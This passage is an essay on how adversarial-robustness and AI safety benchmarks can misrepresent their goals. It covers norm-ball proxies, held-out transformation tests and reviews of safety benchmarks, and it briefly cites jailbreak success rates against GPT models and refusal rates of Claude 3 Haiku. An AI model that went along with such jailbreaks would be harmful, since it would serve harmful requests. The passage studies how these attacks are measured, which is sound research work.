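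A popular score draws work away from other problems. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate 12 safety problems by importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness is the only one with the lowest rating for neglect, which they reserve for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Yet they describe robustness to unforeseen attackers as "fairly neglected". According to the FAR.AI essay, too, robustness has received a great deal of attention but made only modest progress.

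These are researchers' judgements rather than measurements of lost opportunities. Without norm balls, some of the people who studied them might have worked on realistic attacks, but others might have left the subject. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite the number of norm-ball papers as evidence that clear rules encourage research. *Devising ML Metrics* adds that a benchmark's popularity attracts more users. This may explain why researchers kept using the norm ball after its weaknesses were widely known, but popularity would help a good benchmark just as much.

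### Proposed remedies

Gilmer and colleagues wanted to keep using proxies, but they called for a wider range of them, each matched to a kind of attacker. One would be a scale from invisible changes to changes that begin to damage the content, so that a defender could choose the part that fits a given threat. They warned that the best available measures of similarity relied on neural networks, which makes them circular in the same way as LPIPS.

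Their more practical suggestion was to hold out whole families of changes:

1. List several families of transformations that people agree preserve an image's content, such as edits to the background, added lines and rotations.
2. Train the classifier on some families and keep at least one out of training.
3. Measure its accuracy on images from the families it has not seen.

The test can use random members of each family instead of the worst one, which avoids the hard search that made robust accuracy unreliable. Holding out a family matters because networks can learn to handle one they were trained on. Gilmer and colleagues note that networks trained on the distorted text in CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines, came to read it better than people do.

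They also accept that random changes do less damage than deliberately chosen ones, so a good score would not prove security against a skilled attacker. ImageNet-UA later combined unseen distortions with a search for harmful settings. But designers can become familiar with any public collection of held-out changes, and adding random variation helps less than it seems to. *Devising ML Metrics* points out that a program that produces endless examples by varying one number adds only one dimension to a test.

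Gilmer and colleagues thought that researchers should first solve particular problems when attackers may build an input from scratch. They praised earlier work on spammers who misspelled suspicious words to get past filters. The researchers built a filter that withstood this common attack, though it did not stop every possible spam message. In other applications, the best defence may lie outside the classifier. A voice assistant could announce each command it receives, and a phone can check a face's depth and heat as well as its picture.

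Recent reviews of language-model benchmarks suggest that weak links between scores and goals are common. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are uncertain because two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues recommend defining what a benchmark should measure, separating it from other skills, and choosing test items that represent the whole task.

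*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how poorly chosen test items can mislead. An earlier study concluded that jailbreaks worked best on requests about political activity, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the requests in that category did not reflect truly harmful behaviour, so a model that answered them had not necessarily failed.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 tested only for risks that the designers already knew about, and just two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. They describe many scores as proxies for proxies, because designers first reduce safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the replies to a number. To reconnect such scores with actual use, they propose

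estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that type.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of a collection of real conversations, and sexual requests about 5.9%. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 91,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request per 111, which is about 800 times as frequent. The paper reports the sexual figure as 0.12% of queries, but its own inputs give 0.90%. The formula also counts every reply that is not a refusal as equally bad.

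Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that are attacks (1%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average loss per case ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year. Most of these inputs are rough guesses, but the calculation shows how much a benchmark leaves out. For an image classifier, robust accuracy would supply only the failure rate, and someone would still have to estimate how often attackers use small changes and how much each error costs.

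These remedies sometimes conflict. *Devising ML Metrics* advises against updating a benchmark often, so that scores stay comparable. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to change as new risks appear and affected people report harms. Numbered versions would help, since researchers could keep an old test for comparison while adding a new one, but they would have to stop treating the old score as the main goal.

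Disclosing what a benchmark leaves out also has limited effect. RobustBench warned that small norm-limited changes may not represent real attacks, but researchers kept competing for higher scores. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu's team reviewed explained which risks they left out. The reviews also do not show that following their advice leads to safer systems, because they assessed benchmark design, not outcomes after deployment.

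### How far one case can support a rule

The norm ball shows that solving a well-defined part of a safety problem does not always help solve the rest, but a single example cannot establish how often such proxies fail. People study it partly because its score so visibly failed to track its goal, while a proxy that works may attract little criticism. In cryptography, at least one formal game has served security well.

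The case also lacks a comparison, because no similar field studied adversarial examples without norm balls. Image classifiers improved, training data grew and attackers changed during the same years. Researchers therefore cannot separate the proxy's effects from those of a very difficult problem. Measuring the proxy's effects would require comparing many proxies, chosen before anyone knew how well they had worked, and recording what each was meant to achieve.
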